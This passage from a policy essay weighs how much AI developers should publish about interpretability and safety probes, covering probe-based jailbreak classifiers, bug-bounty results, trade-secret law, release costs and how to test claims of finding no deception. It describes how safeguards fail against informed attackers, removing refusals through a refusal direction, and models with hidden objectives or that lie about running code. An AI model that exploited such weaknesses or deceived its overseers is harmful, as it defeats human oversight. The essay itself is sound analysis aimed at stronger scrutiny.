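The same survey gives an example of a finding that could help a rival. Some research suggests that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, may not make effective use of all the model's layers. If a leading developer discovered this about its own best model and published it, a competitor that trained in the same way could use the finding. It can be stated in one sentence, so it might well appear in a paper that withheld every number.

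The clearest gains are in how much computation safeguards need. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic combined probes with a separate classifier to detect attempts to get dangerous help from Claude. The combination used about one-fortieth of the computation needed to run one larger classifier on everything. This makes protecting a model more efficient, but it doesn't make the model better at mathematics or coding.

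Anthropic's openness about one probe method helped a rival, Google DeepMind, detect cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested a scoring rule that an Anthropic team had published the year before. The rule keeps a running average of the probe's scores as it moves through a text, giving the newest token half the weight, and takes the highest average as the final score. The Google DeepMind team copied the rule, including the weight of one half. On very long prompts, it missed 1.7% of attacks but raised false alarms on 13.6% of harmless prompts. The team finally selected a probe of its own design, which missed 3% of attacks and reduced false alarms to 1.2%.

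In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) applied the newer Anthropic design to 20 open models from five families, and its errors followed the same mathematical pattern in each. Wei works at Anthropic and also worked on the original design, so this isn't adoption by outsiders, but it does show that the design works on models unrelated to Claude.

In all these cases, the help came from a general method or finding. Facts about a particular closed model rarely transfer to another company's model, because separately trained models represent concepts along different directions. The vector for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet would not help Google find the corresponding vector in Gemini.

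The concern about helping rivals build stronger models therefore has little to do with what developers withhold. It applies to methods, which developers mostly publish, and hardly at all to feature vectors or the layers where they found them. It could justify holding back an unusual general finding about training or architecture, but the developer could test this by applying the finding and measuring whether general performance rises along with the safety measure. If only the safety measure improves, the concern gives no reason to withhold the finding. If performance rises too, circulating the finding privately for a period is easier to defend than keeping it secret permanently, because others can often reproduce a general finding on open models.

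### Misuse with the weights and without them

Someone who can edit a model's internals can remove its refusals. This is mainly a problem for open models, because editing the internals requires the weights, or at least the ability to change activations while the model runs. If Anthropic published the direction in Claude's activations that governs refusals, customers couldn't use it to remove them, because they can't change Claude's activations.

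Keeping such a direction secret does little to protect open models either, because anyone with the weights can look for the direction themselves. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could do the same, so a published vector would save them some work but they wouldn't need it. The main exception is a developer that sells customers direct control over a model's features. It would have good reason to withhold the vectors it had blocked customers from using.

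Researchers can also reduce the risk by choosing what they demonstrate. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns that more precise ways of locating behaviour inside a model could help people target its weaknesses. It reports aggregate results on simple computation prompts and a small model, and includes no harmful prompts or method of deployment. Its argument is about what counts as good evidence in interpretability, which readers can judge from harmless examples.

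People without the weights can still misuse a closed model by sending it requests. The most valuable information to them would be which requests the safeguards miss. Developers now use interpretability in some of those safeguards, so the case for secrecy is stronger here than anywhere else in this section.

### What Google and Anthropic publish about their probes

A probe is a cheap guard because the model computes its activations anyway. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe multiplies the activations from every layer by a set of learned weights, which gives a score for each token. It then averages the scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word does not set off an alarm. If the result passes a threshold, a second classifier, which Anthropic made by further training Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange. The system then combines the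 two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic ran this system on real traffic throughout December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries.

Kramár and colleagues studied probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and compared them with asking a Gemini model to judge each request. They used a combined error measure that counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Their chosen probe scored 2.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.0%, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. The best combination used Flash on about 8% of prompts and made fewer errors than either alone, although the team warns that the margins of uncertainty are wide.

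The two papers disclose a great deal, and their omissions are narrower than those in most of the cases described earlier.

| | Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Activations from all layers, the averaging method, the weighting of the two scores | Formulas for every probe, pseudocode for the best automatically designed one, a layer halfway through the model |
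| Training | The learning objective and its settings | Settings, and the size of each dataset (3,175 training examples in total) |
| Results | Share of traffic escalated and flagged, hours and number of attempted attacks, number of successes | Rates of false alarms and missed attacks on nine test sets |
| Outside test | Paid attackers with API access | A repeat of the experiments on an open model, Gemma 2, with public datasets |
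| Omitted | The probe's weights, the numerical threshold, the training data, the written rules on which the data are based | The probe's weights, the datasets, the instructions to the Gemini judge, the prompts that generated test attacks, which probe is in live use |

Both papers disclose failures. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed between 2% and 42% of attacks, depending on the test set, and they say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most dangerous questions, for an earlier version of the system. They say this took substantial effort and automated tools, but do not explain how to reproduce the jailbreaks.

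Readers can also use Anthropic's numbers to question its conclusions. The company offered attackers up to $35,000 to make the guarded model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found one in about 198,000 attempts on the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the previous generation. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the new system is the most robust they have evaluated.

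One success is very little evidence. If the two systems were equally strong and 14 successes fell at random among all 893,000 attempts, the new system would have one success or none about 15% of the time. Anthropic had also changed the bounty terms and replaced four of the eight questions between the two campaigns. The evidence that the new system costs less to run is much stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break. Nobody outside the company could have calculated the 15% figure from the success rate alone, and it is hard to see how publishing the counts would help an attacker.

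### Should a safeguard depend on secrecy?

Security engineers distrust defences that work only while nobody understands them. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Designs tend to leak, and a design that many people have examined is more likely to have had its worst flaws fixed. Both points apply to AI products. Anthropic (2026) says in its September threat intelligence report that sophisticated and persistent attackers continuously test its safeguards. They learn about the safeguards by experiment, whatever the company publishes. Outside researchers who would report a flaw are more likely to respect the rules against such experiments, so secrecy may hinder them more.

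However, a probe has no key, whereas the owner of a good cipher can publish its design, keep only a short key secret, and change that key at will. A probe is a statistical classifier that gets some texts wrong, and any detail that narrows down which ones helps an attacker. Kramár and colleagues cite research showing that attackers who know how a defence works can bypass most existing guardrails.

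That research gives developers a reason to withhold some details, but it also weakens the tests they use to show that a safeguard works. Anthropic's paid attackers had access through the API, as a customer would, so their 1,736 hours of work measure how well the system resists people who see only its responses. A developer that keeps a probe's parameters secret should also test the probe against people who have them, and report how much worse it does. If the system fails as soon as someone knows the parameters, its safety depends on nobody leaking them, and the developer should tell the public so, even while withholding the parameters.

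Some of these details are more sensitive than others. The probe's weights, like a refusal direction, have little direct use for a customer, though they would reveal something about the model. For example, Wu and Wei report that an all-layer probe for an open model with 7 billion weights has 100,352 weights, which is the model's 28 layers multiplied by its width of 3,584. The training examples and written rules are closer to what an attacker wants, because they concern the text that the guard should and should not catch. The general design is the least sensitive, and both companies have already published it.

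### How long a delay should last

Delaying publication is often enough when the secret is a particular weakness. In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw commonly tells the company first and publishes after a fixed period, often 90 days, to give it time to make repairs. This has worked for language models. Carlini and colleagues privately told OpenAI and Google how to extract a model's last layer, the companies changed their APIs, and the full method is now public. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit suspected jailbreaks of the cyber safeguards on its Fable 5 model for review.

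The experiments by Wu and Wei give some idea of what a delay can achieve. They trained probes with anywhere from 32 to a million labelled examples and measured the error as the chance that a probe ranks a random pair of examples the wrong way round. Guessing gives 0.5. They found that the error E depends on the size of the monitored model, N (in billions of weights), and the number of labels, D:

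E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

B is a constant that they fit to each family of models and each task. E(N) is the lowest error that a probe on a model of that size can reach, however many labels it has. For the Qwen2.5 family, on the task of telling true statements from false ones, it is

E(N) = 0.15 · N^(−0.22)

Probes need fewer labelled examples on larger models. A probe on the largest Qwen2.5 model, with 72 billion weights, needed about 240 labelled examples to get halfway from guessing to its best performance, while a probe on the smallest, with half a billion, needed about 8,200. If the same holds for closed models, a large developer that learns of a gap in its probe can probably collect examples and retrain quickly. Testing the new probe against ordinary traffic may well take longer than training it.

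More labels cannot push the error below E(N), though. With a million labels, the error for the 72-billion-weight model was still 0.056. E(N) falls by about 14% each time the model doubles in size, so halving it would take a model about 23 times as large. The figures differ on the other five tasks, which include detecting harmful requests inside jailbreaks, but the pattern is the same. So waiting can give a developer time to fix a known gap, but it won't produce a probe without gaps. A developer that promises to publish once its safeguard is reliable may never have to. It is better to commit to a fixed date, with an extension if the developer can show that it is still working on a specific repair.

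Developers can reasonably withhold some details for longer than it takes to fix one flaw. A probe's weights and numerical threshold are useful to the company while the probe is in use, and outsiders need them less than they need its error rates. This reason for withholding them ends when the probe is retired, because each new model needs a new probe. Training data may stay sensitive for longer, because a company may train the next probe on the same examples and reproduce the same blind spots. Dangerous questions and answers, such as those in Anthropic's weapons tests, can stay unpublished permanently, because they would be harmful even if no probe existed. A paper can still give their subjects and number.

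In its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic assesses whether the model might undermine the company's work or oversight. Anthropic says it redacted text from the report if the text would directly increase the risk of misuse, or if it would reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree that the public benefit did not justify. It gives the full text to an internal review team and some outside reviewers. It could help other readers by marking each redaction with its reason and, where the reason is misuse, the date or event that would end the redaction. Text withheld to protect a probe could then be restored once the probe is no longer in use, and readers could see which of the remaining redactions were commercial.

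## Do commercial secrecy and the cost of release justify holding details back?

A developer may want to keep a detail private even when publishing it would endanger no one. Templeton and colleagues mentioned competition when they left details of Claude 3 Sonnet out of their paper, and Anthropic redacts commercially sensitive text from its risk reports. Developers can also argue that a proper release takes too much work.

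### What makes information a trade secret

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects scientific, technical and business information if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and if it has economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, sets a similar test. The information must be secret among people who normally deal with that kind of information and have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

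Trade secrets need no registration, and their protection lasts as long as the secrecy does. An inventor who wants a patent has to publish the invention, and gets exclusive rights for about 20 years. Trade-secret law gives narrower protection. It protects against people who steal information or break a promise of confidentiality, but a rival may make the same discovery independently, or learn it by studying a lawfully obtained product, unless a contract forbids such study.

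Publishing a trade secret ends its protection, since its value can no longer depend on competitors not knowing it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right. Disclosure under a confidentiality agreement does not have this effect. Anthropic could show Sonnet's feature vectors to an outside researcher who had signed such an agreement and still own a trade secret, but it would lose that right if it posted them online, even if it took them down a week later.

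A developer can publish part of its work and keep the rest secret. Anthropic gave up any claim to secrecy in its dictionary-training method by publishing it, but the vectors it did not publish may still qualify as trade secrets.

A company can sue people who take information that meets the legal definition of a trade secret. This doesn't show that withholding the information is fair to the public, because the definition doesn't depend on how much others need to know. The EU directive on trade secrets partly makes up for this by protecting people who reveal a secret to expose wrongdoing in the public interest, and by leaving in force other laws that require disclosure. Some laws on advanced AI, such as California's, let developers redact trade secrets from the safety documents they publish.

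### What would a rival do with each detail?

Developers have a strong case for keeping a model's architecture secret while the model is still on sale. A rival who learned how a successful model divides its work among layers and sub-networks could skip some expensive experiments. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself, a group of four items that includes its size and architecture. OpenAI also changed its API after Carlini and colleagues showed how to measure a model's width, which is the kind of protective step the legal definition requires.

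The secrecy claim is weaker for a single architectural fact. As long as customers could cheaply measure the width of an OpenAI model, the company would have had trouble arguing that rivals could not readily find it out. Knowing that a feature appears two-thirds of the way through Claude is even less useful to a competitor.

An interpretability method can be very valuable to rivals. Anthropic published a probe-scoring rule that it could have kept secret, and Google DeepMind tried it on Gemini. Once a developer has published a method, it can claim secrecy only for the parts it left out, such as its software or training data. Readers also need some settings to interpret a result, such as the pruning threshold for an attribution graph, which is of almost no use to a rival.

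Most findings about a model's behaviour have less competitive value. For example, Anthropic's figure for how often Claude suspected a test does not help Google build Gemini. A lawyer could argue that keeping the figure secret is still valuable, because it might interest customers and a competitor could quote it in a sales pitch. But that value would come from customers not knowing about a flaw in what they were buying, which is a poor reason for secrecy even if it meets the legal definition of a trade secret. A general finding about how to train models has more competitive value because a rival could apply it.

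Failure rates are harder to classify, because a company can own a trade secret in negative results. The official comment on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state trade secret laws in the US, gives the example of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work. A competitor could use that research to avoid repeating the work, but only by knowing which process failed. Lindsey and colleagues reported a success rate of about a quarter for their graphs, and a competitor couldn't learn from that figure what the team tried on the other three-quarters of the prompts. A developer could therefore publish its totals and keep its detailed log of failures private.

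OpenAI has published a comparable figure for one of its safeguards. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which records OpenAI's answers for the Index, includes a test of a monitor for dangerous biological requests. The monitor caught 98.7% of the test cases and missed four, which implies about 300 cases. OpenAI presented this as one of its headline results, so it evidently did not consider the number of misses a secret worth protecting.

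### How often do developers cite confidentiality?

Companies withhold a lot of information but rarely say it is confidential. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, surveyed AI companies about their safety practices. Zhipu AI, xAI and OpenAI cited confidentiality only once between them, when Zhipu, a Chinese developer, declined to describe its technical safety teams, calling the matter "company confidential". xAI answered the same question by reporting three people on AI safety engineering and one on product safety. OpenAI said it had multiple teams but gave no numbers.

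Knowing the size of Zhipu's safety staff seems unlikely to help a competitor build anything, but the public could use it to judge how much effort the company puts into safety. The survey also asked whether developers should disclose the training pressures they apply to a model's written reasoning. xAI endorsed that principle, while Zhipu and OpenAI endorsed only others on the list.

The Transparency Index, in which Wan and colleagues score each company on 100 one-point items, gives broader evidence. The average score in the latest edition, published in December 2025, was 40.69, down from 58 the year before. Harder questions account for part of the fall, since 55 of the items were new and only nine stayed the same. But some companies also stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs published figures for training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's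 *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31.

The companies also disclosed little about their safety tests. Only four of the 13 evaluated their model's risks before release and published the results at launch, and only IBM supplied enough code and prompts for outsiders to repeat the evaluations. OpenAI had released some evaluation code, but the scorers found that it did not appear to cover certain risk tests, such as its cyber range, a simulated network for testing hacking skills.

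Wan and colleagues suggest several motives for this silence. Copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, companies may see their computing power as a competitive advantage, and publishing a model's risks could invite claims from harmed customers. Only the competitive motive concerns trade secrecy. The scores also vary too much for the market alone to explain them. IBM scored 95 and published the cost of building its flagship model, about $10 million, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, though a model that cost $10 million probably contains fewer valuable secrets than OpenAI's best.

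In its answers for the Index, OpenAI often wrote "Not disclosed" without giving a reason, even where a reason would have earned a point. For example, it gave this answer when asked how it pays for licensed data, although the scorers give credit to a company that says a contract forbids it to tell them.

Neither the survey nor the Index covers what companies leave out of interpretability papers. Reporting on Google DeepMind provides more direct evidence about research. The Financial Times, citing seven current and former researchers, reported in April 2025 that the company had made it harder for its scientists to publish. According to the article's opening, which appears in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the company now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved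 publication. It was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could exploit and papers that made Gemini look worse than other models. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, according to the same report, the company had held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

Delaying publication of an exploitable innovation for six months fits the purpose of trade secrecy, and the delay is temporary. Holding back a paper because it makes Gemini look weak protects Google DeepMind's reputation, not its trade secrets. The claims about these practices rest on unnamed sources in one newspaper, and the outlets that repeated them add no independent confirmation. Google DeepMind has also continued to publish unflattering results, such as the missed attacks in its 2026 paper on probes for Gemini.

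### Would developers share less if they could not keep secrets?

The best argument for secrecy is that full disclosure could weaken the incentive to do interpretability research. The research is expensive, and a developer that had to give away everything it learned would bear the cost while its rivals shared the benefit. It might then do less research, and it might stop publishing, especially if publishing one finding obliged it to release everything behind it. The public would then lose the partial accounts it gets now.

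Google's experience gives this argument some support. Its researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI and others built their businesses on it. A current researcher told the Financial Times that they could not imagine the company releasing such a paper now. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs a Norwegian AI company, takes the opposing view. She fears that projects as important as AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, would no longer be released as readily. Both may be right, since a policy that protects Google's investment can also greatly harm other researchers.

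Participation in the Transparency Index offers weaker support. Fourteen companies submitted reports in 2024, but only seven did in 2025, when the questions were harder. The drop could mean that companies withdraw when asked for too much. The reasons companies gave for declining in 2025 included that they were not AI developers, that this kind of transparency did not suit a business selling to other businesses, and that the team was too busy. None of these is a fear of losing secrets, although companies don't always give their real reasons.

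The incentive argument is weaker for interpretability because a developer keeps many of the benefits of this research after publishing it. Cheaper safeguards, for instance, save Anthropic money whether or not Google has them too. Developers also already publish the general methods that rivals can use most easily. Requiring them to report a count of failures as well would give competitors nothing to copy, so it should barely reduce the commercial return on the research. It could make companies reluctant to publish embarrassing results, though. That is a good reason to focus the requirement on findings that a developer uses as evidence that its product is safe, because a developer that withholds those findings can no longer use them as evidence.

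The main objection to secrecy also concerns findings of this kind. Unlike a trade secret, a reassuring finding is valuable because people know and believe it. When a company tells customers and governments that it looked inside a model and found no sign of deception, it asks them to act on that finding. If it then keeps the basis for the finding private, it benefits from the publicity while everyone else bears the risk that the finding is wrong.

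The Monsanto case involved a similar exchange. A company that wanted to sell a pesticide in the United States had to submit data on its effects to the government, and Monsanto objected when the law allowed officials to disclose some of the data. The Supreme Court held that Monsanto could have a claim over data it had submitted under a statutory promise of confidentiality, but not over data it had submitted knowing that disclosure was possible, because it had chosen to trade those secrets for the right to sell. AI developers usually don't need government permission to sell their products, so the case doesn't bind them, but they also give the public information to gain something of commercial value.

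Where an independent inspector exists, defenders of secrecy can fairly argue that people often rely on evidence they never see. Airline passengers, for example, trust inspectors to check maintenance records. An outside assessor can likewise examine confidential material without making it public. OpenAI gave outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, early access to its o3 model. Where nobody outside the company has seen the basis of a finding, the developer should present the finding as its own unverified opinion and give it less weight when deciding whether to release the model.

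The objection matters less when a developer doesn't use a finding as evidence that its model is safe. Anthropic did not use the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet this way, so keeping the feature's vector private did the public very little harm.

### What a full release costs

Google's releases show how much is involved in publishing interpretability tools in full. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models, covering every layer of two models and a few layers of a larger one. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, announced in December 2025, covers every size of the newer Gemma 3.

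| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights | Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion weights |
| Data stored | About 20 pebibytes of activations (22 petabytes) | About 110 petabytes |
| Numbers trained | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |
| Help for users | Tutorial and online demonstration | Online demonstration |

The storage grows quickly because the researchers save a list of activations for every token. In the Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights, each list has 3,584 entries. At one location in one layer, a typical training run needed

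8 billion tokens × 3,584 numbers × 4 bytes ≈ 115 terabytes.

Lieberum and colleagues recorded about 14 petabytes of activations for one model, from three locations in each of its 42 layers. They kept the files because recomputing them even once would have cost at least ten times as much as storing them for up to 100 days. They also used more than a fifth of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Few universities could afford this, and the team cites the high cost as one reason research outside industry has been limited.

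However, most of the expense is in making the tools, and the finished tools are small. A trillion numbers at four bytes each take up about 4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive and is less than a twenty-thousandth of the data that Google DeepMind stored for Gemma Scope 2. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would take up about one terabyte if the model's width is 4,096. Anthropic already paid to train it in 2024, so the cost of training doesn't explain why it remains private.

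A useful release also needs documentation. Lieberum and colleagues listed which dictionaries exist for which layers, measured how accurately each one rebuilds the activations, and wrote a tutorial. They also chose a permissive licence for the tools, separate from the Gemma models' licence. This takes weeks of skilled work, perhaps months, and the team may then have to answer users' questions.

Other researchers do use such releases. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) draws on the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders and argues that many of the features in transcoders are "neurons in disguise". If so, some of the features researchers extracted with transcoders were already visible as single neurons. Outsiders could reach this result because they had both the transcoders and the models. Few people could make the same use of a dictionary for a closed model, so documenting it would bring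 much less benefit.

Expense also doesn't explain why Anthropic has not released its natural language autoencoders for Claude. A better explanation, though Anthropic has not given it, is that the method trains copies of the model under study, so releasing the verbalizer for Claude would mean releasing a modified copy of Claude. The weights of a commercial model are among the industry's clearest trade secrets.

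### Code that outsiders cannot run

An older dispute shows the difference between releasing software and describing what it did. In January 2020, researchers at Google Health and partner institutions reported in *Nature* that an AI system could detect breast cancer in screening X-rays. They did not release the training code, because it depended on Google's internal tools, infrastructure and hardware. In October, Haibe-Kains and colleagues replied in the same journal that researchers had ways of sharing such code, and that the paper lacked details others would need to repeat the work. The Google team then published more details of how it had trained the system but still did not release the code.

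The effort required was a plausible reason to withhold the code, since rewriting it to run outside Google could take months and the result might be of little use to a hospital. Effort did not explain the missing training details, which the team already had and could add in a few pages.

The same is true of the number of prompts that interpretability researchers tried and how many failed. The team knows these figures, or could know them by keeping a list. In exploratory work, nobody records every idea, and researchers may disagree about what counts as a failure, so the team can give an estimate and label it as one, as Lindsey and colleagues did in a single sentence. When a finding will support a model's release, the team can define failure in advance and record every attempt, which for 1,000 prompts means a spreadsheet with 1,000 rows. By comparison, companies in the Transparency Index had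 four to six weeks to answer 100 questions, many of which required information from several departments.

### Which details each ground covers

Commercial secrecy justifies withholding the full architecture and training recipe of a model still on sale, and the unpublished parts of an interpretability method, such as its software. It also gives a developer some reason to keep trained dictionaries and transcoders, which are expensive to produce and could give rivals clues about the model. Most of these justifications should end once the company retires the model. For a general finding that rivals could exploit, commercial secrecy justifies only a delay, such as the six months reported at Google DeepMind.

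The work and expense of release are good reasons for a developer to refuse to build new tools, rewrite internal code for outsiders, or run a public service on an expensive model. They could also excuse a developer from documenting a large set of tools that almost nobody outside the company could use.

Neither commercial secrecy nor the cost of release justifies a developer in withholding the size of a dictionary, the settings for pruning a graph, how it chose its examples, or how many prompts it tried and how many failed. The developer already has this information or can easily record it, and a rival could do very little with it. The same usually applies to the exact wording of a test prompt, unless the prompt would help someone misuse the model.

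## What is lost when nobody outside can check a claim?

When a developer withholds the evidence behind a finding, nobody outside the company can catch a mistake in it. This matters most when the developer uses the finding as evidence of safety.

### What would prove a finding wrong

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that interpretability researchers relied too much on intuition, and that this had already produced some misleading conclusions. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want claims that are falsifiable, that others can reproduce, and that predict where a model will fail.

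The claim that Claude 3 Sonnet has a bridge feature meets the first standard, at least for someone who has the model and the feature vector. That person might find, for instance, that the feature also responds to texts unrelated to the bridge.

Such tests can catch errors that the original researchers had no reason to suspect. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and chooses the masculine "El doctor". If researchers find a neuron that drives this choice, but every doctor in their examples is a man, the neuron might be responding to the profession, which would suggest bias, or just to the person being male, which would not. Telling these explanations apart requires new sentences. Lee and colleagues also cite a real case in which researchers found a feature for refusing requests in chat conversations, but it failed to carry over to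 ordinary web text in the same model.

A critic also needs to know what a claim assumes. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) audits ten papers, including the one on Claude 3 Sonnet. Its main criticism is that researchers cite good test scores as evidence that one part of a model causes a behaviour, without stating the assumptions under which those scores would show causation.

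Even careful explanations can turn out to be incomplete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes research on small networks trained to do a kind of algebra. One team worked out the method the networks had learned, a second argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third found both incomplete and gave a broader account that covered them. The later teams could do this because anyone can train and inspect such a network. With Claude, only Anthropic's staff and people it gives access to could do the same work. The staff may be excellent critics, but they use the same tools as the original team and work for the same company.

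### Why "no sign of deception" is so hard to refute

The statement "we found no sign of deception inside the model" describes the result of a search, and it would still be true if the model turned out to be deceptive. To learn anything about the model from it, a reader has to know how likely the search was to find deception if it was there.

Barez and colleagues give two hypothetical examples of how a team could miss deception in a model. It might examine 30% of the model's computations when the deception is in the other 70%, or check the 1,000 features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour when the deception runs through features with harmless labels. Many tools also study a simplified stand-in for the model, such as a transcoder, which may lack a mechanism that exists in the original. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to state how much they examined and to word their conclusions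 narrowly. For example, they could report finding no deception circuit among the parts with the top 10% of attribution scores, instead of saying that no such circuit exists.

Outsiders cannot verify a developer's claim about a model's internals by testing what the model writes. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that such tests tell us about outputs in the test environment, and cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective. Suppose a developer says it searched a model's internals and found no hidden objective, and a customer then catches the model lying about having run some code. The developer could reply that the lie was an ordinary mistake, that its search covered other situations, or that it had searched an earlier version. Any of these replies might be true, but the customer can't check them, so nothing the customer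 finds can disprove the developer's claim.

A developer could make the claim much easier to refute by reporting that a probe at a named layer, run on 2,000 listed prompts, never scored above a threshold set in advance. It could add that the same probe caught 70% of the copies of the model that researchers had trained to deceive. Someone with access to the model could then repeat every step, and other readers would at least know that the probe missed 30% of those copies.

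Setting the threshold in advance matters because researchers who choose one after seeing the result can usually find one that it passes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which studies small open models, makes this case for mechanistic claims in general. If a result misses a threshold set beforehand, researchers can't quietly weaken the claim to match the result. With a private model, readers also need some proof that the threshold was set first, such as a dated document.

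Some people object that interpretability is too immature for outside checking, since a probe can give reproducible results without tracking what matters. The *Position* paper on behavioural tests partly accepts this objection and argues that regulators should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove if researchers cannot make evidence from inside models reproducible enough. Similarly, a developer that cannot show its evidence should claim less about its model.

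### What one clean result is worth

Selective reporting can make a clean result much less informative. Suppose, as an illustration, that an analysis comes back clean 90% of the time in a safe model and 30% of the time in an unsafe one. The second figure matches the imagined probe that catches 70% of deceptive models. A reader who starts out thinking the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and then learns of one clean result, should reason as follows:

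P(safe | clean) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

Now suppose that the developer runs five independent analyses and announces a clean result if it gets at least one. All five would raise the alarm in an unsafe model only 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% of the time, so the developer would have something clean to announce in the other 83%. In a safe model it almost always would. The reader's calculation becomes

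P(safe | at least one clean) ≈ (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.83) ≈ 0.55

The announcement is worded the same way in both cases, but in the second it barely changes the reader's belief. With ten analyses, the figure would be 51%.

If the developer reports all five results, the evidence comes back, and it can point either way.

| Clean results out of five | Chance in a safe model | Chance in an unsafe model | Probability that the model is safe |
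|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 0.2% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 33% | 2.8% | 92% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 13% | 36% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 31% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 36% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0.001% | 17% | Under 0.01% |

When a developer runs five analyses on an unsafe model, the most likely outcome is one clean result and four alarms. If the developer published only the clean result, readers would see the same announcement as they would from a developer whose five analyses were all clean.

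These figures assume that the analyses are independent, but real analyses of one model often share data and blind spots. If all five always agreed, publishing only one would do no harm, because the other four would add nothing. Most real cases probably fall in between. The result also depends heavily on how often an unsafe model looks clean. If that happened 80% of the time instead of 30%, one honestly reported clean result would raise the reader's estimate only from 50% to 53%. Developers therefore need to publish how often their method misses known problems, as well as how many analyses they ran.

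Secrecy about the number of analyses also hurts honest developers. If a company reports a clean result and a reader thinks it equally likely that the company ran one analysis or five, the reader should be about 63% confident in the claim. A developer that ran only one analysis could have raised that confidence to the 75% it deserved by adding a sentence to say so.

Researchers can select favorable results without meaning to mislead anyone. They choose a layer, a dictionary size, a threshold and a set of prompts, and when the first attempt looks odd they try another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Some points in the scan appeared active because the team had tested thousands and deliberately not corrected for the number of tests. Psychologists faced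 a similar problem when many of their published results failed to replicate. They began registering analyses in advance and correcting for multiple tests, and the paper recommends comparable safeguards for interpretability research.

A developer that mentions one analysis may well have run only one, so not mentioning others is not evidence that it hid them. But without knowing whether it ran others, readers cannot tell whether to believe 75% or 55%.

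### How open must a model be?

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) focuses on scientists who use commercial models in their own research. It defines a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text, and it identifies three problems with drawing conclusions from such a model.

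A proprietary model may change over time. On one test of whether numbers are prime, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Companies also retire models, after which nobody can repeat the research done on them.

Outside researchers face a credit assignment problem because the product contains more than a language model. A hidden system prompt, a filter or a calculator may be responsible for what they see. They also face an information restriction problem because text alone often can't answer their question. For example, a researcher might test whether a model understands the physical world by giving it a story about a camper who stuffs an old sweater to use as a pillow. The researcher needs to check whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water" as the stuffing, which isn't possible when a closed model returns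 only text.

Their verdicts depend on what the researcher wants to show.

| Aim | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
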